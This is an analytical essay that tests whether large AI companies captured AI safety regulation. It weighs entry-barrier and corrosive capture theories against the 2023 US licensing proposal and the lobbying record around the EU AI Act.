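# Is AI safety regulation captured by large technology firms? The charge tested against who lobbies for and against the bills

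## The capture charge and how it can be tested

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated industry, or part of it, at the public's expense. Economists developed the idea half a century ago with industries such as oil and trucking in mind. Since 2023 critics have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), as the US Congress, several American states and the European Union have debated or passed laws on the safety of the most capable models. Such laws may require frontier developers, the companies that train these models, to publish safety plans, report serious incidents or undergo outside audits. A few established firms, or incumbents, do most of that training, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

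Critics accuse these firms of two nearly opposite things. Some say the incumbents want safety laws because they keep smaller rivals out, which is entry-barrier capture. Others say the incumbents prevent, weaken or dismantle the rules that would bind them, which Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, two Harvard scholars of regulation, call corrosive capture. One company could be guilty of both, on different bills or at different stages of the same bill. But the accusations can be tested, because each implies that a company will ask lawmakers for different things.

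### Andreessen's version of the charge

Marc Andreessen (2023) made the best-known statement of the entry-barrier charge in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023. Three weeks earlier, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had suggested to a Senate panel that the government license advanced AI. Andreessen divided the people calling for AI rules into two groups, named after supporters of American Prohibition. The "Baptists" sincerely believe that society faces disaster without new rules. The "Bootleggers" stand to profit from the rules, as sellers of illegal liquor did from Prohibition. In AI, he argued, these are chief executives who would make more money in a cartel of government-approved vendors, protected from competition by startups and open-source developers.

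He argued that the Bootleggers win because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. His evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010. Reformers had wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but in his telling, the big banks co-opted the reform and are now much larger than before.

This argument could hold even if AI is dangerous. Andreessen considers the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, but he also wrote that the Baptists give the Bootleggers cover even when the Baptists are right. The argument depends on showing, for a particular law, that some large AI companies would profit from the rule, that they worked to get it, and that the final text gave them what they wanted. Andreessen showed none of this for AI. The passage names no company or bill, and its one worked example comes from banking. He still concluded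 that big companies and startups should build as fast as they can, that the government should refuse the big ones a protected cartel, and that open source should face no regulatory barriers.

Andreessen cofounded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, annotating Andreessen's essay, objected that Andreessen questions everyone's motives except his own, though he grows richer as AI succeeds. The objection is fair, but it doesn't weaken his argument, because an investor in startups can be right about incumbents.

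Andreessen later repeated the Prohibition parallel in a podcast interview that Fortune (2023) reported in July. *The Little Tech Agenda*, published in his newsletter pmarca, extends the charge to business history in general, saying that successful companies "pull the rope ladder up behind them". a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* also accuses advocacy groups, saying that their work often entrenches incumbents in the name of protecting the public.

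*Law Proofing the Future*, by the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026), makes a scholarly case for the capture charge. Dickinson argues that new technologies bring wonder, then fear, then legislation. Because the benefits of a badly designed rule go to a few organised firms while its costs are spread thinly over everyone else, companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technology to the general law of fraud, injury and contract. A company that feared a strict safety law would welcome that result, and if it lobbied for it against the public interest, it would be engaged in corrosive capture, which is the other charge.

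### The theories behind it

Dickinson's reasoning goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler (1971) argued that industries demand regulation because the state can improve their economic position, for instance by keeping out new rivals, and that politicians supply it to groups that can offer something in return. According to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, they offer lobbying, campaign money and jobs after politics, which a small group of producers can organise better than a large number of ill-informed consumers. Stigler therefore concluded that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

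Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Later writers have narrowed the article's main claim. An essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that private interests distort regulation but rejects the inference that regulation must always do more harm than the problem it is meant to fix.

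The amendment that matters most for AI came from Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarizes his view that a rule can do good on balance and still hurt competition. Drug companies must prove to the US Food and Drug Administration that new drugs are safe and effective, and large established firms bear that expense far more easily than small innovators do. Dodd-Frank made banking safer, but at a cost that drove many smaller banks out of the market. Andreessen cited the same law, but he argues that the big banks took over the reform, whereas Peltzman's explanation requires only a safety rule that is expensive to follow. Small banks disappear under both explanations, so to tell which is right, one would have to know who asked for the expensive provisions.

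Andreessen took the terms "Baptists" and "Bootleggers" from Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission and who published the idea in 1983. Yandle's example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported on principle and which left the Sunday trade to bootleggers. He argued that some regulations last because they are backed by a coalition in which one partner provides the moral case and the other has money at stake. The Baptists may still be sincere and the rule may still be a good one. But the theory suggests looking at the details of a rule, because the partners should disagree about those even though both want the rule. A Baptist can accept an exemption for firms too small to do the feared harm, while a bootlegger has reason to oppose it because he wants the rule to restrict his competitors.

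It may seem odd that a company would ever want a rule that costs it money. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how it can pay in "Raising Rivals' Costs", also from 1983. Suppose a rule raises a large firm's cost by Δc per unit. It raises the rivals' costs as well, so they charge more or sell less, and the large firm can lift its own price by Δp. If the large firm goes on selling q units, its profit changes by

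q × (Δp − Δc),

and the rule pays whenever Δp is greater than Δc. A licence that costs every applicant the same sum can meet this condition, because the large firm spreads the sum over far more sales.

If a law exempts small rivals, their costs stay the same and Δp falls to nearly zero, so the large firm pays to comply and gains almost nothing in return. A bill's revenue or computing-power threshold is therefore more direct evidence about this theory than any statement of support. An exemption does not fully answer the charge, because a small firm may expect to grow past the threshold, or may build its products on a model whose developer the law does bind. Large firms also compete with one another. A law that requires extensive safety tests adds little to the costs of a company that already runs them, but raises the costs of a large competitor that does not.

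Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that industry can use its influence to get less regulation than the public interest requires, as well as more. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, who have looked most directly at capture in AI, follow them in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers, so a bad law that no company influenced is not capture, and neither is a good law that companies lobbied for. Their definition covers lobbying to weaken rules, but they observe that most commentators on AI use the term only for Stigler's model, in which incumbents support stringent rules to block newcomers.

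### Four questions to ask of a bill

The theories lead to different expectations about the record of any actual bill, and four questions bring the differences out.

| Question | If entry-barrier capture is at work | If corrosive capture is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Who took which position? | Incumbents back a binding rule; small firms oppose it | Incumbents oppose the rule, or back it only in a weaker form |
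| What changed in the text, and at whose request? | Incumbents ask for more duties, or for wider coverage that takes in small rivals | Incumbents ask for fewer duties, later dates, lower penalties |
| Whom does the final text bind? | Small firms and open-source developers as well as incumbents | Few firms, or firms that already do what the text requires |
| Who gained from the outcome? | Incumbents, as rivals leave or never enter | Incumbents, as they escape a cost and the public loses a protection |

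Whether the incumbents gain from a law depends on what it is compared with. If a mild law passes after a strict bill has failed, they are better off than under the strict bill but worse off than under no law at all. An answer to the last question has to give both comparisons.

Companies' positions on bills are the easiest of these facts to find but the weakest evidence of motive, because companies back rules for many reasons. Among the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, a policy analyst thought that some firms might sincerely want to put public health and safety first. Grantmakers at a foundation suggested that a large company may favour regulation for political advantage while its competitors are doing something unpopular. A former congressional staffer suspected that large companies want their existing practices written into law, which would spare them new spending and force competitors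 to meet the same standard. A company may also support a mild bill to head off a harsher one. A firm, or even a single executive, can have several of these motives at once.

Opposition is no easier to interpret than support. A firm may fight a bill to save money or because it thinks the bill is badly drafted. Defenders of the entry-barrier charge can also reply that a firm may feign opposition to a rule it wants, knowing that lawmakers distrust a law whose targets welcome it. Public statements alone cannot rule this out. But if support and opposition are both taken as proof of capture, no conduct could ever count against the charge. Heavy spending to kill a bill, or private requests for amendments that gut it, are better evidence of real opposition, because a company that secretly wants the bill has no reason to do either. Wei and colleagues report, from press accounts, that many companies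 that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, which is the opposite of feigned opposition.

People can allege capture in order to defeat a rule. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations that seem to serve the accuser, and they list Andreessen and his firm among their examples. They also cite L. Adler's 2021 study of Boston, where talk of capture helped make the deregulation of the city's ride-for-hire trade look legitimate. An accuser's self-interest is a reason to check the charge, but it doesn't make the charge false. The charge can be tested against the bill's text and history, whoever makes it.

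*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, partly because interest groups could capture it. Yet the paper grants that technology companies have been remarkably unlikely in recent decades to lobby for rules that shield them from competition; the large ones have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. The paper is more concerned that lawyers, schools, the healthcare industry, banks and media companies might try to sway a regulator, since AI may threaten their business. Neither column of the table covers capture by these groups outside the AI industry.

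"Capture" also has no meaning without an idea of the public interest, and people disagree about what that is. Wei and colleagues asked the experts they interviewed what AI regulation should aim for, and collected 14 distinct goals. Harm prevention was by far the most common, coming up in 15 of 17 interviews. Someone who puts innovation first may see an amendment that removes an audit duty as an improvement, while someone who puts harm prevention first may see it as corrosive capture. Both can accept factual answers to the first three questions, but the answer to the fourth depends partly on values.

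### What policy experts feared in early 2024

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 people in January and February 2024 and kept them anonymous. The participants were a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people from American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four from civil society in the EU and Britain. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

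Most of these experts feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, duties placed on the businesses that deploy a model rather than on the developer that trained it, and reliance on self-regulation. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One of them said that building barriers to protect their market position was not yet a goal because developers had not yet successfully commercialised their products, a reason that will no longer hold once they do. Another, an economist, thought that regulatory barriers to entry did not apply in a field of billion-dollar training runs. That argument is stronger for the most capable models, where the cost of training already shuts most firms out, than for a small company that adapts someone else's model. Most of the interviewees did not think that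 industry had captured American AI policy at the time, and the paper warns against claiming that it had.

The experts named agenda-setting most often as a way companies exert influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Agenda-setting means framing the debate before anyone drafts a bill. For example, companies tell policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China, or they publish voluntary safety policies that then become the template for a law. A former congressional staffer added that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they know more than the government does.

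Direct advocacy came next, named in 13 interviews. Ten experts named academic capture, in which industry shapes research through its money and computing power. Nine named information management, such as withholding details about how a company trained its model. Seven pointed to the media, and seven to the status of technology executives, whom politicians enjoy spending time with. Only four thought donations and gifts important at the time. One of the four singled out a16z, which had announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology. This expert said many elected officials took the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

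This evidence is informed opinion from a small, non-random sample, gathered before any state had passed a law on frontier models. The sample included no company staff, who might have described their employers' aims differently. Still, while "capture" in public argument mostly meant barriers to entry, people close to the policy process worried about the reverse.

### The records and their gaps

Agenda-setting leaves few documents, and the private dinners and meetings that several of the experts described leave almost none. The evidence about who wanted what in a bill therefore comes from a handful of formal records, each of which is incomplete.

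Signed letters, testimony and company statements are the best evidence, because they commit a named organisation to a position on a date. Bills change from month to month, so a letter against the April version does not prove that the organisation opposed the August version. In some letters, the organisation takes a position of "support if amended", promising support only if the legislature makes named changes. Reporters sometimes count such letters as support and sometimes as opposition. These letters are most useful for their lists of demands, which one can compare line by line with the later text.

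In California, committee staff write an analysis of a bill before its hearing and list the organisations that have registered support or opposition. The analyses also describe amendments and sometimes name who sought them. The lists don't show how much effort each organisation made, so one that sent a single form is listed the same way as one that sent a team of lobbyists.

Much of the opposition on such lists comes from trade associations, which lobby for their member companies. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that the associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two European experts said that larger corporations may have more control over what the associations decide. An association also gives lawmakers the impression that the industry agrees. But a member may disagree with its association, or may be content to stay silent on a bill while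 the association fights it. Membership alone doesn't show which is the case, so an association's letter doesn't prove any single member's position.

Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, companies and lobbying firms report every quarter which issues and bills they worked on and roughly how much they earned or spent. They need not state which side they took or divide the sum among the bills, so a report can show that a company was interested in a safety bill but not whether it supported or opposed it. The reports are good evidence of the scale of lobbying. A count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which Wei and colleagues cite, found 120% more lobbyists working on AI issues in 2023 than in 2022, with industry employing 85% of them.

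Public comments are the closest thing to a full written record of the arguments. When a US agency proposes a rule or requests information, anyone may submit a comment, and agencies post most of them online. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used these comments to test the suspicion that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information nobody else can match. The study gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI, across ten agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing short submissions, duplicates and the like. A language model then extracted the sources each comment cited, with accuracy scores of 0.81 to 0.86 (1 would be perfect) against a human-labelled sample.

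Companies cited less than every other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities included 2.4 times as many citations as companies, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of companies, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of companies. Tran and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour in which companies assert their positions and leave the legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

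Commenters of all types commonly cited their own work. More than half of those for whom the team could measure it did so at least once, and just 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all such citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. Universities' own work made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses, which contradicts the statement in the paper's discussion that business commenters refer most often to their own research.

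The results count against one mechanism of capture in one venue, but they do not measure influence. Tran and colleagues did not examine the purpose of the citations and had no regulatory outcomes to compare with the comments. Their description of civil society groups as "honest brokers" who widen the choices before a regulator is therefore based on how much those groups cite, not on what they asked for. A company with good access to regulators may not need citations. Tran and colleagues also note that industry has large advantages in lobbying, in congressional testimony and in the media, a channel that Abeba Birhane and colleagues traced in 2026.

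Even when an agency visibly responds to a comment, the comment may not have changed the rule. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. They also repeat Carpenter's caution that a rule matching what one group wanted does not by itself establish capture. The group may have persuaded the regulator with a good argument, or the regulator may have reached the same decision anyway.

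## The 2023 proposal to license advanced AI

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. OpenAI was asking for the kind of rule that the entry-barrier charge describes. The other two witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience who had become a critic of the AI industry.

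### What Altman asked for

In his opening statement, Altman said tentatively that the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities, according to a rush transcript of the hearing (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He was more definite when Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms, proposing a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass set tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would audit compliance.

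Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the licensing threshold would fall. Altman answered that a compute threshold would be easiest, though lawmakers would have to move it as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. He said startups, individual researchers and open-source developers below the threshold would come under a different framework. He told Senator Peter Welch that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and warned against burdens that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He added that small developers would still have to follow some rules, because a smaller model can also do great harm.

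Altman thus volunteered an exemption that a firm seeking to keep out competitors would oppose. But the examples he gave Ossoff were based on a model's capabilities, so a startup whose model could help design a pathogen would have needed a licence however few people it employed. Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, and not for what models could do at the time. OpenAI was therefore offering to accept a rule that would not yet have applied to any of its products.

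His written statements differ slightly. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested "licensing or registration requirements", which would have let Congress choose the milder of the two. In *Questions for the Record*, his answers to the senators' follow-up questions, dated 22 June, Altman (2023) supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. He listed as unsolved how to define such models and how to avoid unduly burdening smaller firms. Five weeks after the hearing, the intended exemption still had no wording.

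Others besides Altman wanted an agency, but the industry was divided. The law firm Pillsbury listed Senators Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker among the idea's supporters at the hearing. Marcus, who had no share in OpenAI's profits, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires for drugs. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. When Graham asked whether there should be a new agency, she said "I don't think so", but she conceded that some AI tools might need a licence and later told Booker she could imagine a specialised agency.

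The witnesses and senators also discussed capture. Marcus warned of rules so heavy that they "keep out the little players". Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and suggested letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Hawley's idea would have affected OpenAI at once, whereas the licence would not. If Altman had been offering a distant licence to head off lawsuits, one would expect him to resist it. Altman replied that he thought people could already sue, and that clearer laws would be good. In his written answers, he warned that overly strict liability could lead companies to censor their models, but also that lax liability would let them profit at society's expense.

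### The proposals on paper

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, published a blueprint for governing AI nine days after the hearing. It proposed licences for the developers of highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. Microsoft was one of the few large suppliers of such data centres, so the second licence would have applied to Microsoft itself, but it could also have protected it from competition by smaller cloud companies.

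*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, made the fullest argument for a licence. It set out three building blocks for regulating the most capable models. The first was safety standards, developed by experts from many fields. The second was a set of disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protections that would let regulators see what developers were doing. The third was a way to make developers comply, with options ranging from voluntary certification to fines to a licence, which a developer might need to release a model widely and perhaps even to train one.

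Seven of the paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation, four of them OpenAI. An eighth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks. According to a note in the paper, authorship doesn't imply that the individual or their employer endorses every claim. Even so, the paper was close to OpenAI's position. It names air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as industries that need licences, and Altman had named the same four in the same order in his June answers.

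Yet the paper is more cautious than a company seeking a quick barrier to entry would want. Anderljung and colleagues would license only the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They wrote that regulation can increase the power of incumbents and that its designers should actively combat this, and they suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply. To guard against capture of the regulator, they listed familiar remedies, such as independent expertise and a waiting period before former officials may work for the companies they oversaw. A company could have endorsed these reservations without giving anything up, since none of them was yet in a bill. Still, one would not expect to find them in a proposal meant to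 keep competitors out.

### Why a licence can keep rivals out

Under a disclosure duty, a company may release its model as long as it reports what the law requires. If the report is false or missing, the regulator can punish the company afterwards. Under a licence, the company may not release the model until the regulator approves it. Requiring approval first is useful if the model could cause irreversible harm, but it also gives the regulator power over who may compete.

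Suppose a license application costs $10 million and takes six months. A company with 100 million customers spends ten cents per customer, while a newcomer with one million spends ten dollars. During the wait, the established company keeps selling its existing models, while the newcomer pays for staff and computing with nothing to sell. The newcomer's investors also face the risk that an official will refuse the license, in addition to the risk that the product will fail. A disclosure duty also costs a small firm more per customer, but it involves no waiting and no risk of refusal.

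The proposed tests might have favoured OpenAI. The company had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it, according to Altman's written testimony, and he proposed requiring everyone working on the most powerful models to test them internally and externally before release. That fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. But a company that believed in its own safety practices and thought others should adopt them would be expected to propose the same thing, so the overlap between OpenAI's practices and the proposal cannot alone establish its motive.

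### Who would have needed one

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team who now runs a fund that builds AI startups, argued in October 2023 that some large companies were stoking fears of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Around the same time Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Both men had something at stake. Meta was giving away its models' weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone can use to run a model, and a licence might have stopped that. But Meta was also an incumbent, so LeCun's objection shows that the largest companies had different interests in licensing.

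The usual reply is that a high threshold would have covered only a few rich firms. A startup adapting another company's model would not have had to apply for a license. Altman told Senator Booker that few companies would be able to train true frontier models anyway because of the resources required, and the economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues made a similar argument.

This reply holds for the first year or two, then weakens. Anderljung and colleagues themselves observed that other developers commonly match or improve on a new result within one to two years. In one of their examples, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting a Meta model to try to recreate ChatGPT, though later research suggested that models made this way fall short of the original. If the law had fixed a level of capability in 2023, more models would have crossed it each year, including cheaper ones from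 small firms. A compute threshold would avoid much of this problem, since small firms use less computation, but it would miss a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

The threshold helps open-source developers at the frontier even less. Anderljung and colleagues call open-source models an important public good, but they also say it may be prudent not to release the most dangerous capabilities openly until developers can show that doing so is safe. They wanted developers to keep monitoring a model after release and to update its safeguards. A company can do this for a model it runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot change the copies that others have downloaded. If those duties had become licence conditions, they could have amounted to a ban on openly releasing the most capable models.

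So the critics were right about a company like Meta, and about anyone who hoped to publish a model as capable as OpenAI's best. Their case was weaker for ordinary startups, which the proposal would probably not have covered at first. When Booker asked about concentration, Altman replied that it had dangers but also benefits, because there would be fewer companies to watch closely. He added that consumers needed a choice. This answer was the closest he came at the hearing to defending a concentrated market.

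### Whether anyone lobbied for it

Testifying for a licence is different from working to get one passed. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, thanked Altman and Montgomery for meeting senators privately to help "guide what we're going to do", and Altman's written testimony mentions a discussion that month with the President and Vice President. Hendrix's transcript does not show whether licensing came up in the private meetings. Supporting LeCun's accusation of lobbying would require evidence that it did, or a draft of the licence that a company had sent to Congress.

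The written answers suggest a less determined effort. Kennedy asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release, which a licensing law would need. Altman described how OpenAI reviewed its own models but gave no list of tests and no pass mark. A company trying to get a licensing law passed would have had good reason to supply that list. In the same months, OpenAI was also lobbying in Brussels to soften the EU's AI Act, which lawmakers already had in draft.

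The companies certainly helped set the terms of the debate. The May hearing was the first of six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, which Leach (2026) studied in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. The 21 people who testified came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach argues that such hearings let companies shape what lawmakers believe about AI, and therefore which kinds of regulation lawmakers consider feasible. This is the agenda-setting that the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named most often. It is a plausible account of the May hearing, where the senators heard from two company executives and one outside critic. But Graham, Welch and Marcus made their own arguments for licensing, and Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants before he asked Altman whether he agreed.

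In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley turned the idea into a framework for legislation. Under it, an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. This was stricter than Altman's proposal, which would have exempted existing models. The framework also included the right to sue that Hawley had wanted, and conflict-of-interest rules to protect the licensing body from capture. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, welcomed the framework before the subcommittee that month. His statement is better evidence of support than Altman's testimony because Smith was responding to a written plan. But the framework was an outline, not a bill, and Congress has never enacted a licence for advanced AI.

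By the time Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he had changed his position. Fortune (2025) reported that he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and contrasted this with his earlier proposal for a licensing agency. He also told the senators that making developers get government approval before releasing a model would badly hurt the American lead in AI. An approval before release is what he had asked for two years earlier. (OpenAI moved again in September 2026, when it called for mandatory national rules.)

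The change is hard to reconcile with a long-running plan to build a barrier against competitors. OpenAI had more competitors in 2025 than in 2023, and so more to gain from keeping them out. Defenders of the charge could answer that the competition now came from China. An American licence would have raised OpenAI's costs but not those of Chinese developers, so OpenAI could not have raised its prices to cover the difference. On this view, OpenAI followed its interest both times. But at the 2023 hearing, Altman had already mentioned the danger of slowing American companies while China moved ahead, in the same answer in which he asked Congress to spare small firms. He may simply have come to give that danger more weight, or he may have adjusted to a new administration that disliked regulation.

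Altman's 2025 testimony fits corrosive capture better, but he did not defeat a licensing bill, because none was close to passing. The licensing proposal had failed while he still supported it, and its failure spared OpenAI a cost and its rivals a barrier.

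## The European Union's AI Act

When Altman proposed a licence to the Senate in May 2023, Congress had no bill that could include it, while the European Union (EU) had been working on its AI Act for two years. Companies could object to the European draft clause by clause, and freedom-of-information requests have revealed many of those objections. They are therefore much better evidence than the American hearings of what the incumbents wanted from a binding law.

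### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The draft regulated uses of AI, banning a few, such as social scoring, and putting strict duties on "high-risk" ones, including hiring, education and law enforcement. It left out general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. According to minutes that Schyns (2023) obtained for *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, the Commission saw no need to define such systems because the law would cover only their high-risk uses. Schyns wrote for Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on the EU.

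The elected Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, must both agree to an EU law. Both changed the draft, as Schyns and Corporate Europe Observatory's later report, *Byte by byte* (2023), describe.

| Date | Whose text | Treatment of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission | No duties on the models themselves |
| December 2022 | Council | Some high-risk duties, with the details left to the Commission for later |
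| March 2023 | Parliament's two lead negotiators | Systems like ChatGPT count as high-risk |
| June 2023 | Parliament | Not high-risk by default, but separate duties for "foundation models", the large models on which others build |
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy | A code of conduct, with no penalties at first |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Documentation and copyright duties for all; safety duties for the most capable |

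Under the final text, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and can't do. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists further duties for providers of models that pose "systemic risk". They must test the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against cyberattack.

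The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, but may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless their model poses systemic risk.

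Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) wrote in March that GPT-4 was the only system in the world that met this threshold. More models cross it as companies train larger ones.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent requests for information in late August, and by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It has not named the companies, and a request does not mean that it has found a violation. In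 November it was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft asked for

In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they worried the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. That September, the company sent the officials a seven-page white paper, which TIME later obtained and published alongside *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, but it acknowledged that customers could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI also described its own precautions at length and implied that they should be enough to keep its systems from being classed as high-risk.

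OpenAI also made narrower requests. It asked lawmakers to drop a proposed amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass as human work, arguing that a duty to label AI output would be enough. It wanted exemptions for harmless uses in sensitive fields, such as drafting a job description or an exam question. It also asked to be allowed to update a model quickly for safety reasons without a lengthy official assessment first, a request that is hard to describe as an attempt to weaken safety.

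Parliament's text of June 2023 omitted the amendment that OpenAI disliked. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the advocacy group European Digital Rights, who read the paper for TIME. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another advocacy group, thought that a new exemption for AI that merely assists human decisions also closely matched OpenAI's wishes. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The match does not prove that OpenAI caused the change, because bigger companies and some members of Parliament wanted much the same thing.

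The white paper preceded Altman's Senate testimony by eight months, and critics have called the two positions hypocritical. But the two rules would have cost OpenAI very different amounts. The high-risk label would have applied to GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, which OpenAI already offered, whereas the licence was for future models. The label could also have burdened smaller developers of similar systems, so a company that wanted a barrier against them had a reason to support it, but OpenAI asked EU lawmakers to remove it.

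Google and Microsoft wanted the duties to fall on deployers, the businesses that use a model for a particular purpose. Google told the Commission in July 2022 that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the Act's requirements would be difficult or impossible for them to meet. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which then chaired the Council, that nobody could comply with the high-risk rules without knowing what a tool was for. This argument has some merit, because a developer can't check whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly if it doesn't know that a customer has built one. But only the developer can inspect the training data, which any unfairness may come from.

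Groups representing small firms disagreed about whether to oppose the general-purpose rules. BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft created in 1988, circulated a letter in September 2022 urging the EU to reject the rules, partly for the sake of small developers. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who runs the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had approached some small firms in his network to sign it. He advised the firms not to because he saw no benefit for them. Schyns argued that exempting general-purpose models would shift the compliance burden to Europe's small businesses. Allied for Startups, an advocacy network sponsored by Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, signed the letter. It said that it forms its positions with its startup members and that the rules would have covered many European startups too.

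The request to move duties onto deployers fits corrosive capture fairly well, since the incumbents would have escaped the rules. It would also have raised small firms' costs, but the incumbents had little to gain from that because most of those firms were their customers rather than rivals.

By September 2023 Parliament had put duties on foundation models into its text, and the companies then tried to soften them. Microsoft welcomed Parliament's approach as more targeted than the Council's, but it wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models not yet on the market. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. The US government suggested that the experts who check foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent. The final Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them but lets developers do the testing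 themselves. This outcome is consistent with Microsoft's specific request to delete the references to independent experts, which makes it some of the better evidence for the corrosive charge in Europe.

The incumbents did not always agree. In October 2023 the negotiators considered a top tier of "very capable" models that would face regular outside checks. Microsoft argued on 13 October that the Act should cover only the most capable category of models. A few days later Google asked negotiators to reject the tier. Corporate Europe Observatory regards Microsoft's position as a tactical move to get weaker models exempted, and it may have been. But The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that Microsoft and its partner OpenAI would both have been in the top tier. On that estimate, Microsoft was asking for a rule that bound itself and spared smaller rivals, which is the opposite of what the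 entry-barrier theory predicts.

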